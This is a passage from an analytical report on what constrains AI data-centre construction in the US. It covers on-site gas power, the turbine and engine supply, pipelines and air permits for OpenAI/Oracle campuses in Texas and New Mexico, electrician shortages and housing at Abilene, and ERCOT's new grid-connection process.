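Few developers will find an empty factory of the right size beside a gas supply, and the October ruling makes it legally risky to run turbines without permits. Developers can copy xAI's on-site power generation much more easily. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generating equipment for AI, about 20 GW of which was ordered in the second quarter of 2026. They exclude announcements that aren't backed by an equipment order.

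Much less than the 75 GW on order is running. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US data-centre IT capacity by the end of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an off-grid site also needs spare generators and has to power its cooling. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT capacity and at least 2.1 GW of generation, from more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. At that ratio, the 75 GW on order would support about 50 GW of IT capacity. Some of those orders belong to projects that will fail or to speculators who have no site.

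The Shackelford campus has no grid connection, which makes it a more demanding test than Colossus 1, where the turbines were only a bridge to grid power. It is also about ten times the size of the first Colossus cluster. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start operating imminently. If it runs well, other developers will find it much easier to persuade customers and lenders that they don't have to wait for a utility.

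An off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, which is unlikely to deter a large AI company. Holbrook and colleagues say that selling access to AI models can now bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year, enough to cover the plant in under three weeks, though this is a best case for the leading developers. SemiAnalysis puts revenue from renting out the computers at $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rate the plant would take about half a year's revenue, still a good price for avoiding a queue of several years for a grid connection.

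Smaller developers have a harder time. Lenders want a signed customer before they will finance the plant, customers want a credible completion date, and the developer can't give one without paying deposits on equipment, for which it needs the loan. xAI avoided this problem by building the plant for its own use, most likely with shareholders' money.

#### Turbines and engines

Manufacturers have sold out of gas turbines, and the first open delivery slots are now after 2030. Utilities want the same turbines, and some buyers have resorted to buying delivery slots second-hand. In the clearest public example, a buyer paid 16 percent above the fixed price for an earlier slot, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

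Developers have therefore turned to reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines and are in less demand from utilities. Supply is growing quickly. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid data-centre orders, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes the Shackelford engines, plans to expand production from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. This supports Dean and Patel's view that suppliers respond to price, though much of the increase will come too late for sites due in 2027.

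Portable engines that stay for less than 12 months can also still qualify for the federal nonroad exemption, which large turbines can't. But a permanent plant needs a permit whether it uses engines or turbines, and Holbrook and colleagues say one can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can be permitted faster because they emit far less. Texas authorised one proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee. Nebius switched to 328 MW of fuel cells at its New Jersey site after permit delays. But fuel cells have not yet run a multi-gigawatt site, and a cheap, fast permit doesn't show that a project has a customer, funding or a gas supply.

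#### Gas supply

The US has plenty of gas, but an off-grid site needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity and a contract that guarantees delivery even when demand is high. Texas is the easiest place to get a pipeline. A developer there can build its own with approval from one state commission, federal permits for crossing water, and agreements with landowners. One developer budgets $120 million for a 31-mile extension. The developer of a private line can't use eminent domain, so one unwilling landowner can force a new route.

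Pipelines that need federal approval take longer. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line for the power plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus will take 19 months from its federal filing to first service, even though it has no compressor stations. That is three or four times as long as a company starting from nothing would need to fit out an empty factory. Suppliers can truck in compressed gas for a while, but pipelines remain the long-term plan.

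The gas contracts also help outsiders judge which projects are serious. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generation but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW. It may sign more contracts, or it may have asked for the largest permit it could imagine needing.

#### Reliability

The average US grid connection supplies electricity about 99.93 percent of the time, or all but roughly six hours a year. Some off-grid developers plan for 99 to 99.9 percent, or 9 to 88 hours a year without power, and hope to improve on that by connecting to the grid later.

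AI training makes the job harder because thousands of chips start and stop work together. At Colossus 1 the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries. Turbines also pollute more when they run below about half their capacity, so a fluctuating load can threaten a site's permit too. An isolated site also has to produce the surge of current that trips a breaker during a short circuit, which the grid would otherwise supply. Engines and turbines can do this, but batteries and fuel cells often need extra equipment.

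Jenbacher engines can need a major overhaul after 60,000 to 80,000 running hours, which is 7.5 to 10 years at 8,000 hours a year. With 500 engines, Shackelford would average at least one major overhaul a week. Installing the engines also takes electricians, so the power plant competes for workers with the data centre it supplies.

Some buyers are becoming less strict about outages. Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for its dependable grid supply and left out on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips. If customers accept a few more hours of downtime a year, developers can order fewer spare generators for off-grid sites too, and the same factory output will supply more sites.

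## Stargate in Abilene: finding enough electricians

xAI saved months by starting with empty buildings. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, a Texas city of just over 100,000 people, began as scrubland, and its builders had to bring in several thousand workers. The campus has eight near-identical buildings and can draw about 1.2 GW. A company called Crusoe is developing it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

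### Two buildings, then eight

In March 2024 about 25 people, including architects, engineers and contractors, met at Crusoe's San Francisco office to plan the first buildings, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. Crews began clearing land at the end of May. Six months into the project, Crusoe asked the same team to build eight buildings instead of two, and work on the extra six started in March 2025. At that point the plan was to power up the first two in the first half of 2025 and finish all eight by mid-2026, Data Center Dynamics reported. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2025) lists 22 June 2026 as the date for the fit-out of building 8.

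The table compares these plans with the estimated opening dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The March 2026 target comes from building permits cited in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

| Buildings | Planned | Running (estimated) | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | first half of 2025 | September and December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | May 2026 | 412 MW |
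| 5 and 6 | mid-2026 | September 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | mid-2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW |

The first two buildings were less late than they look, because their planned dates are for first power and the estimates are for full operation. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six working buildings, the last count that a company has confirmed. The date for buildings 7 and 8 is an extrapolation. In March 2026 building 8 looked about as far along as building 3 had in September 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that it needed seven more months, as building 3 had. But by the table's date, building 3 needed eight, which would move building 8's date to late November.

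Construction was still quick. Crews worked around the clock on the first two buildings, and Crusoe announced that they were in operation 12 months after vertical construction began, the shortest time Cleanview has measured. The whole campus took about two and a half years, counting from land clearing.

### Who built it

ENR reported 2,785 crew members on site in late July 2025 and an expected peak of nearly 5,000. The actual peak was higher. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) reports more than 5,600 construction workers a day, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* quotes the company thanking 7,000 tradespeople who come to the site daily. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reports Oracle's figure of 9,000 construction jobs, which may count everyone hired over the life of the project.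 The companies have a reason to prefer large numbers, because Abilene cut the project's property tax by 85 percent partly in return for jobs. A peak of around 6,000 seems a fair guess.

The electrical contractor, Rosendin, had more than 1,200 people in Abilene in mid-2025, some from as far away as California and Maine. Its workforce there later peaked at about 1,800 craft workers, and its West Texas sites employ people from 37 states, according to Associated Construction Publications. Crusoe said it prioritized local hiring but needed specialists from elsewhere.

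Higher pay drew electricians to the Abilene site. A local electrical contractor told The Texas Tribune that he could afford $20 an hour, while the data centre paid $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance. With overtime at time and a half, a 60-hour week at $35 comes to about $2,450, or more than $120,000 over 50 weeks. Some data-centre electricians make over $150,000, according to The Star's *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas* (2026).

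Housing the workers was harder than finding them. The head of Abilene's housing authority says the city was short of about 5,600 homes even before the project (Chow, 2026, *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City*). By February 2026 almost every motel and RV park was full, and some workers were living in their cars. Average rent had risen by $1,000 in a year to $2,395 a month, and by August it was close to $2,600, more than in Austin. The housing authority used to place 80 percent of voucher holders within 90 days and now places about half. In June a local university said more than 100 of its incoming students had nowhere to live.

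KEYJ reported that the city council approved more RV parks, including a temporary one with about 957 spaces. According to Bisnow, companies that used to house oil and gas crews now serve data-centre sites, and one provides housing near the Abilene campus. At camps run by one such company, Target Hospitality, contractors typically give their workers free rooms and meals for as long as they are on the job. None of these accounts mentions workers turning down jobs in Abilene for lack of housing. The housing shortage seems to have hurt residents much more than it hurt the construction schedule.

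### Did a labour shortage delay the campus?

In published accounts, nobody blames a lack of workers for a delay at Abilene. Rosendin's general superintendent told ENR in 2025 that the company hadn't struggled to fill its crews. The only serious threat to the schedule that he described was a change of equipment, which could have delayed the work by 154 days. After 84 office staff worked on the changes, the delay was 28 days.

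Rosendin's president later said that equipment was sitting on site waiting for electricians to install it, and that the city issued permits quickly. He meant the remark about equipment as praise for Crusoe's purchasing, but it also suggests that electrical work was on the critical path. The contractor had enough electricians for the plan, but more of them might have finished sooner. Both men were speaking to the trade press about a valued customer, so they had little reason to complain.

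A hidden labour problem would most likely show up at Buildings 3 and 4. Oracle said in March 2026 that the campus was on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. Satellite images from 24 March show both buildings apparently complete, but with fewer cars outside than at the two already running. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, notes that they still weren't online in June, though Epoch AI had estimated an earlier date. The delay happened mostly indoors, and wiring, testing, late chips or the power supply could have caused it.

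The evidence of shortages is better at OpenAI's other sites. Oracle moved some of them from 2027 to 2028, largely because of labour and material shortages, according to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025). Abilene was due in 2026, so it was probably not among them. Construction executives also said that sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, in a Financial Times report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The Financial Times report dealt with OpenAI's campuses in Shackelford County and Milam County, among others. Oracle and OpenAI deny that any of these projects are late.

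The Shackelford County project is just across the county line from the Abilene campus and needs the same trades, so Abilene may have stayed fully staffed partly by hiring workers that project needed.

### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI abandoned a plan to expand the site from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. Talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

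The Information, a technology news site, gave a more specific reason, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware: power for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a newer generation of chips. Winter weather had also disrupted the liquid cooling and taken several buildings offline for days, which may have contributed. None of these accounts mentions labour.

Microsoft took the site within weeks. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* that Crusoe will build two more buildings and a 900 MW power plant there for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 MW of IT power at the site in the last quarter of 2027. The change of customer therefore didn't eliminate the capacity, and it probably caused little delay, since the power wasn't due until 2027 anyway. The expansion also gives Abilene's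 crews another year of work next door.

### The houses that waited

Abilene's house builders ran short of electricians. Gene Lantrip, who builds homes there, told The Texas Tribune that a house now takes two months longer to build than before the data centres came. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead men and several helpers to the campus. Another local firm, WE Electric, lost five workers, some of whom had worked for the owner for five or eight years.

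The two-month figure is one builder's estimate for one city. Other outlets have repeated it as though it described all of Texas, but there is no evidence that it does. The pay gap makes the story easy to believe, however, and Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) describes workers moving to data centres nationwide. Those with the right technical skills can reportedly double their wages by moving, which leaves less capacity for other kinds of construction.

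A forecaster who looked only at data centres would miss most of the shortage. The Abilene campus got its electricians because it could outbid everyone nearby, and this delayed the building of houses. The newcomers needed those houses, so the delay must have added to the rise in rents. ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), an article from a consultancy's magazine, lists hospitals, water works, highways and factories among the other projects that lose workers this way.

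### The national figures and who publishes them

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that the US has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. About 71,000 of the electricians work in Texas. An apprenticeship usually takes four to five years, and about 20,000 electricians a year are expected to retire.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects roughly 81,000 openings for electricians a year. An opening appears when someone retires or changes occupation, or when an employer creates a job. Employers fill most openings, so the figure does not measure a shortage, though journalists often present it as one. *Texas Data Centers Are Stealing Electricians From Homebuilders*, an article by de Boer for a gadget site, mistakenly gives 81,000 as the number of electricians who graduate each year.

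Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimates that construction needs 349,000 net new workers in 2026 (reported in Fore, 2026, *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat*). The estimate covers every trade and every kind of building. The association's members would benefit from a larger supply of workers, and it campaigns for a new temporary visa programme for skilled labour.

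The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers says electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data centre. A high figure helps the union in wage talks and in recruiting apprentices. The cost of electrical work presumably includes switchgear and cable as well as wages, so its share of the total is a poor guide to how many of the workers are electricians. At Abilene, Rosendin's 1,800 craft workers were about 30 percent of a peak workforce of 6,000.

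Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the shortage of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's US data centres, and says some electricians commute from 75 miles away. His account deserves more weight than most because Microsoft has little reason to advertise that its expansion is slow, though it would gain from public money for training.

Oxford Economics, which sells construction forecasts, reported in July 2026 that building costs had risen more than 7 percent in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, against 3.9 percent nationally. The firm expects data centres to make up only 4.5 percent of US construction in 2030. It concludes that the limits on construction are increasingly regional, and that managing labour is now as important a competitive advantage as securing finance or permits.

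An average of 481,000 construction workers were unemployed in 2025, according to ThinkSet, but few of them are likely to have the skills in shortest supply. The article lists the hardest jobs to fill as superintendents, coordinators for mechanical and electrical work, digital-modelling leads and commissioning managers.

### How many workers does a gigawatt need?

The number of workers needed at any one time depends on how fast the industry builds and how long each project occupies its crews:

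workers needed = gigawatts added per year × years per project × average workers per gigawatt

Multiplying the first two terms gives the gigawatts under construction at one time. Dean and Patel leave these terms out. They divide Abilene's workforce of 5,000 by 1.2 GW to get about 4,170 workers per gigawatt, then multiply by 100 GW to get 417,000 people. They call this estimate naive. It is correct only if all 100 GW is under construction at the same time, which for two-year projects means finishing 50 GW every year.

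Their figure is also closer to a peak than an average. Abilene's average workforce isn't public. If the workforce peaked at 6,000 and averaged 60 percent of that, the average was 3,600 workers, or 3,000 per gigawatt. Over two years, that comes to 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt.

The hours worked on the first two buildings provide a rough check. Crews had worked about 2.75 million hours by May 2025, or 1,375 worker-years at 2,000 hours each. The two buildings draw about 0.3 GW, so this comes to about 4,600 worker-years per gigawatt. Neither building was finished by then, so a final total of 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt looks plausible.

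| Assumption | GW added per year | Years per project | Workers per GW | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW all at once, Dean and Patel's crews | 50 | 2 | 4,170 | 417,000 |
| 100 GW over five years, same crews | 20 | 2 | 4,170 | 167,000 |
| 100 GW over five years, average crews | 20 | 2 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| As above, but projects take three years | 20 | 3 | 3,000 | 180,000 |

In the last row, the same crews stay on each site for an extra year, so the industry needs 50% more workers to keep building at the same pace. Late equipment can therefore cause a labour shortage, unless the contractor sends workers elsewhere while it waits.

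The formula assumes a steady pace of building. If the industry is speeding up, crews must already be working on next year's larger batch, so a calculation based on this year's additions underestimates the workers needed. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which annual additions more than double in 2027, needs its workforce to grow about as fast.

If 30 percent of the 120,000 workers are electricians, the industry needs 36,000 of them. That is less than 5 percent of the national total, and many already build data centres. But if Texas hosted a quarter of the 20 GW a year, its data centres would need about 9,000, or one in eight of the electricians now working in the state.

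Adding up jobs site by site produces much larger numbers. ThinkSet cites a projection that nearly 3,000 new US data centres could create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs, equal to more than half of the country's construction workforce. That is about 1,600 jobs per site, close to the bottom of the range the article gives for a large site's peak crew. The projection may add the crews together, which would count an electrician who works on four sites in turn as four jobs.

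### Ways to find more workers

Higher pay is the obvious remedy, and AI companies can easily afford it. At a generous average of $150,000 a year across all trades, the 6,000 worker-years needed per gigawatt cost $900 million. The Abilene campus cost about $26 billion per gigawatt including chips, so doubling everyone's pay would add about 3.5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a year's delay scales up to $5.4 billion per gigawatt, so doubling wages would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by two months.

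But in the short run, higher pay mostly moves electricians from one employer to another. This works well for data centres as long as they are a small part of construction and other builders can't match their wages, but less well when data centres compete with each other for electricians.

Travelling crews have the same weakness, because they solved Abilene's shortage by drawing on electricians the rest of the country could spare for one very large site. Rosendin is now working on a second Crusoe campus near Amarillo and expects to employ more than 4,000 craft workers across West Texas. Contractors can get more work from a travelling workforce by keeping it together. At Abilene, crews moved from one finished hall to the next, and the first phase's team went directly to the second without having to be recruited again.

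Since November 2025, Texas has also let electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas transfer their licences without starting over on tests and certification. An official of the electricians' union in Austin told The Texas Tribune that it was too early to see the effect. The change should help Texas, where the demand is, but it will leave fewer electricians in the states they move from.

Training adds to the national total slowly. Someone who starts an apprenticeship in late 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031, too late for most of the dates in *AI 2027*. But apprentices do useful work long before they qualify. The owner of WE Electric, who now hires teenagers straight from school, says they make costly mistakes for about the first four or five months.

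The supply of new electricians is limited more by the number of apprenticeship places than by a lack of applicants. Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places, according to the electrical contractors' association cited by Fore. Places depend on employers and unions, who have reason to be careful about adding more. Nearly a quarter of the union's construction members were out of work during the 2008 recession, and a data centre needs few electricians once it is running. But the workforce grows when demand lasts. The union's branch near Washington, which covers Northern Virginia's data centres, has doubled since 2018 to more than 14,700 members.

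Supervisors are harder to produce than apprentices, because they need years of experience after qualifying. Rosendin committed 180 supervisors to Abilene when it had a little over 1,200 people on site, or roughly one for every seven. A contractor that doubles its crews with newcomers will run short of people to lead them.

Prefabrication reduces the work needed on site. A factory made 672 outer wall panels for each of the first two buildings, in only four designs, and crews enclosed each building in under eight weeks. Rosendin made about 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure through a subsidiary that builds modular power equipment. It also simplified the design by leaving out spare circuits that data centres often pay for and never use.

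Factories still need workers, but the work is repetitive and the workers don't need temporary housing in an RV park. The labour that prefabrication saved at Abilene is hard to measure because nobody has published a comparison with a similar site built conventionally. The figure of 3,000 workers per gigawatt already includes this saving, so a forecaster who starts from Abilene's crews and then subtracts for prefabrication would count most of the benefit twice. To get well below that figure, the industry would have to prefabricate much more, perhaps by building complete computing halls in factories, as Dean and Patel propose.

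## Project Jupiter in New Mexico: an air permit and a pipeline

Project Jupiter, another campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI, had land, money and thousands of workers, but as of October 2026 it still lacked approval for its power plant and the pipeline that would feed it. STACK Infrastructure is developing four large buildings at the site, near Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). SemiAnalysis puts the campus's IT power at 1.3 GW, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 1.75 GW.

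The public schedule had construction starting in the last quarter of 2025 and the campus operating a year later. In September 2025 the county approved $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds, which a local government issues on a company's behalf. OpenAI has contracted to spend more than $150 billion with Oracle on this campus and the one in Shackelford County, so a lack of funds probably doesn't explain the delays.

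### Why 250 tons matters

The developers planned to avoid the grid queue by generating their own power. On 17 November 2025 a company called Acoma applied to the New Mexico Environment Department for permits covering two gas-turbine plants, East and West. It asked to emit up to 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at East and 249.97 tons at West.

The permits a plant needs depend on its potential to emit, which is the tonnage it would release by running at full capacity all year. If a turbine plant reaches the 250-ton major-source threshold for any one pollutant, the developer must install the best available pollution controls, model the plant's effect on local air and usually supply a year of monitoring data. The state has a year to decide once the application is complete, but Holbrook and colleagues note that no national data exist on how long decisions actually take. A minor source needs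 only a simpler construction permit, with at least 30 days for public comment. Plants that could emit 100 tons or more also need a federal operating permit, but the company can apply for it after the plant starts running, so it doesn't delay the opening.

A plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour reaches 250 tons a year if it runs continuously at 259 MW. The two Jupiter plants had a planned capacity of more than 2.8 GW, which would emit more than 2,700 tons a year at the same rate. A large plant can still qualify as a minor source, known as a "synthetic minor", if its developer accepts a binding cap on running hours or fuel. Changing the cap later triggers the full review, as if the plant were new.

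In December 2025 the department ruled both applications incomplete. It found that East could emit up to 521 tons a year and West up to 388, and that caps so close to 250 tons could not be enforced in practice. East would have had to stay below 48 percent of its potential emissions, which was possible if many of the turbines were spares. But its proposed cap was only 1.1 tons below 250, less than it would emit in a day at full output. Maslyn Locke, a lawyer for local residents, said that "everything has to go 100% perfectly" for a plant with such a limit to stay legal, KANW (2025) reported.

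Acoma lowered the cap on each plant to 245 tons. On 22 January 2026 the department accepted the applications as complete and gave notice that it intended to issue the permits. Together the plants could still have emitted 490 tons, nearly twice the major-source threshold, so staying below it depended on treating them as separate sources as well as on the caps. Regulators can count neighbouring plants under common control as one source, and these two would have served a single campus. The department was apparently willing to treat them separately, but opponents would have had a decent argument to take to court.

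### From turbines to fuel cells

The department received about 7,155 public comments, and Environment Secretary James Kenney approved a hearing (Prokop 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). On 23 March the department postponed its decision from 22 April to 21 July. Acoma had also said it was about to amend its applications.

A permit in April might not have been enough, because buyers were waiting years for turbines. Acoma's application for the western plant named two turbine models, "depending on availability for purchase". Acoma also could not run trailer-mounted turbines without a permit, as xAI did, unless New Mexico agreed to a similar exemption.

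On 27 April the developers withdrew both applications and said they would use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead of turbines and diesel generators. Because fuel cells don't burn the gas, they form very little nitrogen oxide. The new plant should emit about 37 tons a year, 92 percent less than the two caps combined. That is far below 250 tons, so the developers no longer needed to split the plant and applied for a single permit.

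Seeking minor-source permits probably saved little time. If the state had accepted a major-source application as complete on the same day in January 2026, its legal deadline would have been January 2027. The deadline for the fuel-cell permit was 23 November 2026, two months earlier. Major-source applications take longer to prepare and states can miss their deadlines, so the minor-source route might still have been faster, but by less than the developers must have hoped.

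### One pipeline for all the gas

Fuel cells still need gas, and the developers had arranged for 400,000 dekatherms a day, enough to supply about 4.9 GW of heat. Fuel cells turn roughly half of that into electricity, so the planned 2.45 GW plant would need almost all of the gas at full output. All of it was to come through one new pipeline, Green Chile. In September 2025 Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, agreed to have the line in service by 15 August 2026.

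An interstate gas pipeline needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The full procedure, under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, includes an environmental review and a decision on that particular pipeline. For more routine projects, a company can use a "blanket certificate", which lets it give notice of its plans and build unless a protest is still unresolved after 30 days. Transwestern chose this quicker route when it filed on 29 January 2026.

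On 20 March the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land, which New Mexico holds to fund schools and other public institutions. On 13 April FERC staff protested because Transwestern had no clearance from the state's historic preservation office, which checks whether construction would damage archaeological or historic sites. Environmental groups also asked to join the case. Transwestern tried in early May to get more time and failed. On 15 May FERC opened a full section 7 review and told the company to study routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that there was no viable alternative.

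Knuhtsen and colleagues present Jupiter as an example of local opposition slowing a well-funded project. That description fits the air permit better than the pipeline. Transwestern had filed without the historic clearance or the right to cross the land, and federal staff made the protest that started the 30-day period. With a later delivery date, Transwestern might have obtained both before filing.

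Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused the route again in July, citing minimal revenue and environmental concerns (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a company with a federal pipeline certificate can use eminent domain even against a state, so FERC's approval could let Transwestern cross state land despite her refusal.

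### The 2029 estimate and its replacement

On 10 June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis thought FERC's records ruled this out and expected first power in 2029.

That estimate is now out of date. On 14 August, the day before the original deadline, Transwestern gave FERC a new in-service date of 1 February 2027, and FERC was moving unusually fast. By September, Holbrook and colleagues expected first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. In July, Epoch AI projected that the campus would reach 1.75 GW of IT power in the last quarter of 2028. If the gas arrives in April or May, Oracle could still meet its date, with a month or two for testing.

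The new estimate depends on FERC continuing to move quickly. To meet the February date, Transwestern needed FERC to issue an order by about early November, faster than it had issued any comparable certificate on record. SemiAnalysis tracked 33 similar projects, and FERC approved none of them before the public comment period closed. At the 19-month pace of the pipeline for Meta's Louisiana campus, Jupiter would get gas in late August 2027 if counted from Transwestern's first filing, or in December 2027 if counted from the start of the full review.

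The state is also contesting the review, which Attorney General Raúl Torrez called "inadequate" in October (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). That month FERC proposed making gas pipelines easier to approve, but a new rule would probably come too late for this one.

Oracle is considering trucking in gas while it waits (Gentin 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). A road tanker of liquefied gas carries roughly 900 dekatherms, so 100 MW of fuel cells would need about 18 deliveries a day, and the full plant would need more than 400. Trucks could plausibly supply part of the first building, but not the whole campus.

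### The second air permit

The state scheduled a hearing on the fuel-cell permit for October. The developers' lawyers asked for an earlier date, arguing that October would leave officials too little time before the 23 November deadline, and the hearing officer moved the hearing to September, KANW (2026) reported.

New Energy Economy, an advocacy group in Santa Fe, then asked the state Supreme Court to step in. The group called the process a "trial by ambush" because the hearing officer had brought the hearing forward and refused requests for discovery, which would have let opponents obtain the developers' evidence. The court paused the proceedings on 23 August and on 1 September unanimously refused to let them partly resume, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court*. KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*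 (2026) reports that the court rejected two challenges to the project in mid-September and lifted the pause. The pause delayed the developers by a few weeks, about as much time as they had tried to save.

In October it emerged that new modelling had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The doubling applies to concentrations, not to the tons the plant would emit, and the plant may remain a minor source. But even minor sources must meet air-quality standards. Oracle responded that it would try to cut the site's emissions by more than 30 percent, Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) reports.

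Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) calls the timetable for the air permit unrealistic. At the end of October, neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule officially on the timetable. It is unclear whether the department met its November deadline.

### What residents object to

Some residents distrust the developers because the plans have changed so much. When county commissioners approved the bonds, the developers indicated that the power plant would produce 700 to 900 MW. Two months later, the permit applications showed more than 2,800 MW, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*. Two residents and a local non-profit sued the commissioners, accusing them of voting on an incomplete application. In *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s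 Power Plan* (2026), Oracle executive Julia Robin acknowledged that people were asking how they could believe a company whose story had changed, and called it "a fair question".

Water is another worry in a county that grows chile and pecans (Michigan Public, *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*, 2026). The developers say fuel cells will greatly reduce water use, and the computers will have closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water.

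Fuel cells help less with the climate. Using all the contracted gas would release about 7.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Heatmap News reports that the developers have asked to emit more than the state's three largest cities combined.

Oracle's main reply is economic. Its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) promises jobs, public revenue and community investment, and says the campus will help keep the US at the forefront of AI. About a quarter of the construction workers already on site are New Mexico residents.

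The residents have a strong case on local air pollution. In March, Oracle (2026) urged the state to approve the turbine permits. Eight weeks later the developers proposed a plant that would emit less than a tenth as much nitrogen oxide. The developers might have switched anyway because turbines were scarce, but the comments and the hearing gave them another reason.

### Which step was holding up the campus?

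The answer changed several times. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the dates available at each point.

| Date | Air permit | Gas | Most likely critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | decision due 22 April | pipeline due 15 August | air permit, then turbine delivery |
| Late March 2026 | decision due 21 July | no right to cross state land | air permit, with the pipeline close behind |
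| Mid-May 2026 | developers have switched to fuel cells | full federal review begins | pipeline |
| Early September 2026 | court has paused the process | first gas expected April or May 2027 | pipeline |
| October 2026 | November deadline in doubt | Oracle considers trucks | pipeline, or the air permit if trucks can supply the first phase |

In September, the air permit had up to five months of slack, from 23 November to late April, minus the time needed to install the first fuel cells. If installation takes three months, the state could issue the permit in January without delaying first power. The court's pause of less than four weeks may therefore not have delayed first power. Using trucks would remove most of this slack, because Oracle could then use the fuel cells as soon as it had permission to install and run them.

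Installation may not be that quick. Fuel cells respond slowly to sudden changes in demand, so they need supercapacitors, which can release stored electricity almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of them, while the largest existing example they cite is 58 MW.

The buildings might not have been ready in 2026 either. By the end of July, more than 2,700 construction workers had worked over 2 million hours, or about 1,000 worker-years, according to Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter*. At the 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt estimated from Abilene, a 2.2 GW campus needs about 13,000 worker-years, or 3,300 for each of its four buildings. If all 2,700 people worked only on the first building, for 40 to 60 hours a week, they would finish it between mid-February and late May 2027. The workforce is growing, which would bring those dates forward, but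 some crews are presumably working on the other buildings. On this rough estimate, the first building would be ready at about the same time as the gas, and the pipeline would have added little to the delay.

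## Texas and Dublin: grid operators that stopped new connections

Project Jupiter's developers planned their own power plant to avoid waiting for the grid. Most developers still want grid connections, but the grid operators in Texas and Dublin stopped granting them. Texas stopped approving large data centres in August 2026, and the pause should last four and a half months. Around Dublin, developers who had no contract by late 2021 faced a wait of about six years.

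### How a large load gets connected in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries most of the state's electricity, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT. ERCOT counts any consumer of 75 MW or more as a large load. The developer of a large load asks the local company that owns the power lines for a connection. Until 2026, that company and ERCOT studied each request separately, so a study could become outdated when another large project requested power nearby.

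On 18 June 2026 the commission approved a new process that studies requests in groups. The first group is called Batch Zero, and a project in it goes through four steps:

1. ERCOT sorts the requests into three classes. A "base load" has already had enough study and keeps the capacity that earlier work gave it. A "studied load" needs more study. ERCOT excludes the rest, which have to wait for a later batch.
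2. ERCOT studies the group together. It tells each project how many megawatts it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032, which new lines it needs and what it has to pay.
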